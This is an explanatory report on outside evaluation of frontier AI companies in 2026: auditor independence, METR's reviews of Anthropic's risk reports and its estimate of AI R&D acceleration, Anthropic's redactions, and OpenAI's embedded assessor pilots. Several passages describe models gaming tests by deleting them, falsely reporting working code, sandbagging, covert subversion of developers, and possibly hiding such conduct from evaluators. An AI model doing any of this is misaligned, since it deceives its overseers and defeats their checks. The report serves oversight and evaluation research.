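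OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the tests used only small systems that were not in commercial service. Charnock and colleagues write that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

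Enclaves are better suited to evaluators with a fixed list of questions, who can agree on a program in advance, than to those looking for an unknown fault. The latter want to read an odd answer, change the prompt and try again, and each new kind of test may need a new agreement.

The EU's rule on logging addresses the same problem through law. The rule suits open-ended work, but the Commission must either trust the developer to obey it or find a way to check. An enclave would provide technical evidence that nobody was watching, but it would be less flexible.

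None of this protects against an evaluator who remembers dangerous answers. If a person has to read those answers, the developer must rely on vetting, confidentiality agreements and restricting the riskiest material to organisations with strong security.

### Doubts about the auditors

An evaluator with full access may still be reluctant to report bad news about a client. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. Another auditor similarly argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News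 Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Critics outside the industry are also worried. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company could use a favourable report on a narrow question to answer complaints about something the auditor never examined.

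Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Under the EU's rules, the Commission is to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies.

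The small number of clients makes financial independence hard to achieve. According to Brundage and colleagues, rules in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees as a threat to its independence. A firm whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, would receive 16.7 percent from each, which is above both limits. The firm could take on other work, or someone other than the signatories could pay it. Brundage and colleagues would require outside payment from Assurance Level 3 upwards. They think that paying auditors regardless of their findings is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract.

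Finding competent auditors is a separate difficulty. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and records, and thinks neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. But many of these specialists hold shares in AI companies, so a strict independence rule could exclude some of the people best able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would let shareholders contribute if they disclose their holdings, but not lead an audit of a company in which they own shares.

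Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, so even a well-qualified auditor may lack good methods. In the sandbagging game, skilled auditors who had the model's weights still got most of their verdicts wrong.

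## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, a few outside evaluators had much more access inside the leading AI companies than an API provides. Most of the published results come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Its work inside Anthropic grew out of a smaller task, checking the safety reports the company wrote about itself.

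### Checking Anthropic's own reports

In 2025 Anthropic drafted a report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the full draft and a version with confidential passages removed, so METR could see what the public would be missing. METR also asked for more evidence, and Anthropic supplied some in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy, and found the evidence generally clear.

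METR was much more critical in May. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. As with clean test runs, a small sample rules out little. If 20 randomly chosen employees all answered "no", up to about 14 percent of all staff might still answer "yes", at 95 percent confidence.

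METR also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research considerably before it could do the whole job, a danger Anthropic had missed in its argument. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of R&D in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating R&D in any of them. Confidential material helped METR find faults in Anthropic's argument, but the conclusion rested partly on evidence anyone could check.

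Much of Anthropic's own evidence was not public, including its internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. In an updated version of the May review, METR said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

### Internal models at four companies

A reviewer who starts from a company's report mostly tests the arguments the company chose to make. In November 2025 METR set out a plan to assess the risk from each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. The first result was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including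 their raw reasoning.

API customers cannot use unreleased models, and the gap in capability can be large. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, gives scores from a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8 percent and Model 2 62.8 percent. An evaluator who tested only the two Mythos models would have underestimated the company's best system by eight points on this test.

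The companies' redactions had little effect at this stage. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise in the Frontier Risk Report, no company had removed anything important to its conclusions. The redactions to METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect that report's conclusions. Sato of METR lists them as details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report.

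### What tests of a finished model miss

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise during training and the developer's own use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan for Apollo's work at OpenAI, which consists of four claims to check. "Subversion" here means working covertly against the developer's intentions.

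1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

An evaluator could test the second claim on a finished model, but testing the first requires training records. Suppose a developer's training program gives a coding model full marks whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model sometimes earns them by deleting the tests. The developer notices and trains the model to stop. The finished model may now be honest, or it may have learned to delete tests only when nobody is likely to look, and an evaluator's own tests might find no problem in either case. The training records would show how often deleting tests had earned full marks, so the evaluator would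 at least know what to look for.

The third claim concerns events that can happen months before a release or involve models the company never sells. If an internal model damages the company's own systems, tests of the next public model will come too late to prevent the damage.

### The September pledges

Details of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, alarmed the field in the summer of 2026, but outside testing remained voluntary. On September 9, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

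Both companies then promised much more. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the access of an employee. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge, saying the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models.

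Employee-like access is an ambitious standard. An employee can open documents that nobody thought to hand over, read colleagues' messages, and ask an engineer why a graph has a gap. An evaluator given a fixed list of files can check them thoroughly without learning that an important one is missing.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

A month before the pledges, METR had started work at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model, and because better models can speed up the research that produces the next ones. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which AI systems build more powerful successors on their own.

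METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. News reports describe the work in slightly different but compatible ways. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe an analysis of data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, along with interviews. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, writes that METR spent 11 weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, a little over 11 weeks, but their combined time was equivalent to only about two and a half people working full-time. That is about 28 weeks of work for one person.

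The team interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. It also saw data on the two main stages of training, the computing power used for each kind of training, the benchmark scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR called this access "unprecedented". METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

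METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a simple version of the theory, a model of ability θ taking a test of difficulty b has an expected score of

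1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A model scores 50 percent on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Suppose an older model scores 50 percent on an easy test and 12 percent on a hard one. If the easy test has difficulty 0, the model's ability is 0 and the hard test's difficulty is about 2. A newer model that scores 50 percent on the hard test therefore has an ability of about 2, even if it never took the easy one. This lets the index compare models from different years, even though developers stop using old benchmarks that have become too easy.

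The next step is to plot ability against time and fit one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress has become 1.9 times as fast. METR estimated a speedup of this size for Anthropic, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

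The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Faisal presents this range as a warning of further acceleration, but Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz both describe it as uncertainty about the current rate.

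METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's old rate of model improvement is 1 and its new rate is 2, the rate without AI would be 1.2. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Inside access changed people's estimates. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Data that include the internal models refute the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, though someone who looks only at released models can still make it. The public had some notice of the acceleration, since Anthropic had announced an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times about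 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

### The factor of two

The clearest benefit of METR's access came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

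METR used figures in the private version to calculate that the speedup behind one of Anthropic's leading indicators was 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, which API requests could not have revealed.

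In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

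### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment before publication. METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

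METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are. The public could not learn even that much about the assessment of MVS that the NSA shared only with IBM.

The redactions matter most for METR's conclusions about the future. METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from increasing, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A bottleneck can greatly change a forecast. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, even an AI that wrote all the code instantly could only double their speed. Whether Anthropic's research has such a limit depends on facts about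 its experiments and computers that only the company and METR have seen.

Anthropic has a believable reason for secrecy, since data on how it divides computing power between different kinds of training could save a competitor months of costly experiments. That reason also applies most strongly to the best evidence. In the spring, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic had attributed the identifiable gains in Claude Mythos Preview to human research rather than AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic gave outside reviewers some of the details.

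Mowshowitz infers that METR published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the unredacted argument is stronger. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. The full version might therefore persuade some readers and leave others less certain than METR's headline figure suggests.

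METR's conclusions differ in how much they owe to inside access and in how much of their support the public can see:

| Conclusion | Evidence | Could API tests have supported it? | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | METR's tests; the lack of public reports of such automation | Largely | That METR ran its tests well |
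| Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence | The survey's design and answers | No | The miscounted answer; METR explains its other objections |
| Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before | Scores of internal models, mostly on internal benchmarks; redacted evidence | Only for released models, which give a less clear picture | The internal scores and the redacted evidence |
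| AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration | METR's judgement from interviews and internal data | No | Most of the reasoning |
| Anthropic's July models may have crossed its early warning threshold | The private risk report and other internal data | No | The private figures |
| No bottleneck was in sight | Analysis that Anthropic redacted | No | Nearly everything |

Outsiders cannot recalculate Anthropic's version of the index either. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

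Readers also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR real and complete data. The interviews offered some protection, because false figures would have had to be consistent with about fifteen conversations. But a team of two and a half people could not have checked every number at its source.

### Parliament's request

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report by December 4. Failing that, he wanted an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal.

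Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the omitted information. Her one reason for all the redactions was that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

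Byrne (2026) answered the same day with a narrower request for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a committee that agrees not to publish it. This is a strong reply to White's argument, though Anthropic could still object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. However, it had already accepted that risk with METR. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

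### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. OpenAI calls the visiting staff "embedded assessors". It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documents, but each group gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment.

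| Evaluator | What it will assess | What OpenAI will open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, reports of suspected misbehaviour |
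| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, OpenAI's written safety arguments |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, which it will study with its own software |

The checkpoints are an important addition because they could show METR how a model's behavior changed during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose a model falsely reports that its code works in one attempt in 1,000 at the start of the run, one in 20 halfway through, and one in 1,000 again at the end. A customer who tests the finished model will probably think the problem is trivial. METR could find the peak, examine what training was rewarding at that point, and then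 test whether the false reports had stopped or the model had become better at hiding them. The terms Mowshowitz quotes let METR set its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI agreed to open only one run in this first phase, so a problem in another run could go unnoticed.

Apollo is sending six people for four months and plans two reports. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff work on OpenAI's premises, use OpenAI's devices and need OpenAI's approval before they start. They take no payment. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

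Goodfire works more like a contractor. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

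### Publication and attestation

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its report under similar terms. It can appeal decisions about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

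Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, under a stricter condition that bars it from publishing any results about that model. The committee will get the complete findings, but the public will read only about released models, even though outsiders have no other way of testing the internal one.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety check was off for two weeks in July, Apollo could publish that if it found the gap in the records. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

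This rule is defensible, since the engineer may have misremembered or may know only some of the facts. But it would benefit a company that keeps poor records, because Apollo would be less likely to confirm anything without the company's help.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics agreed that the pilots were useful but said they fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing".

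Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to report that a manager had ignored a warning would therefore have good reason to stay silent, though one with a routine technical point might not mind.

According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These could show what staff thought of a problem before they wrote the official account of it. The messages also contain personal matters and plans unrelated to safety, so a company has reasons to limit access, but OpenAI could have offered a search of its safety teams' channels.

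Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners but that it has not met Altman's commitment, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger commitment.

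OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally.

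OpenAI has agreed to open checkpoints and training data, whereas the published accounts of METR's work at Anthropic mention mostly measurements, forecasts and interviews. Even deep access does not resolve Von Arx's objection, which is about who chooses what the evaluators examine. METR can investigate a suspicion anywhere within one training run, while Transluce needs permission each time it wants to go beyond its original list.

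The lack of a common standard is also becoming a weaker excuse, because the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. It will also publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.
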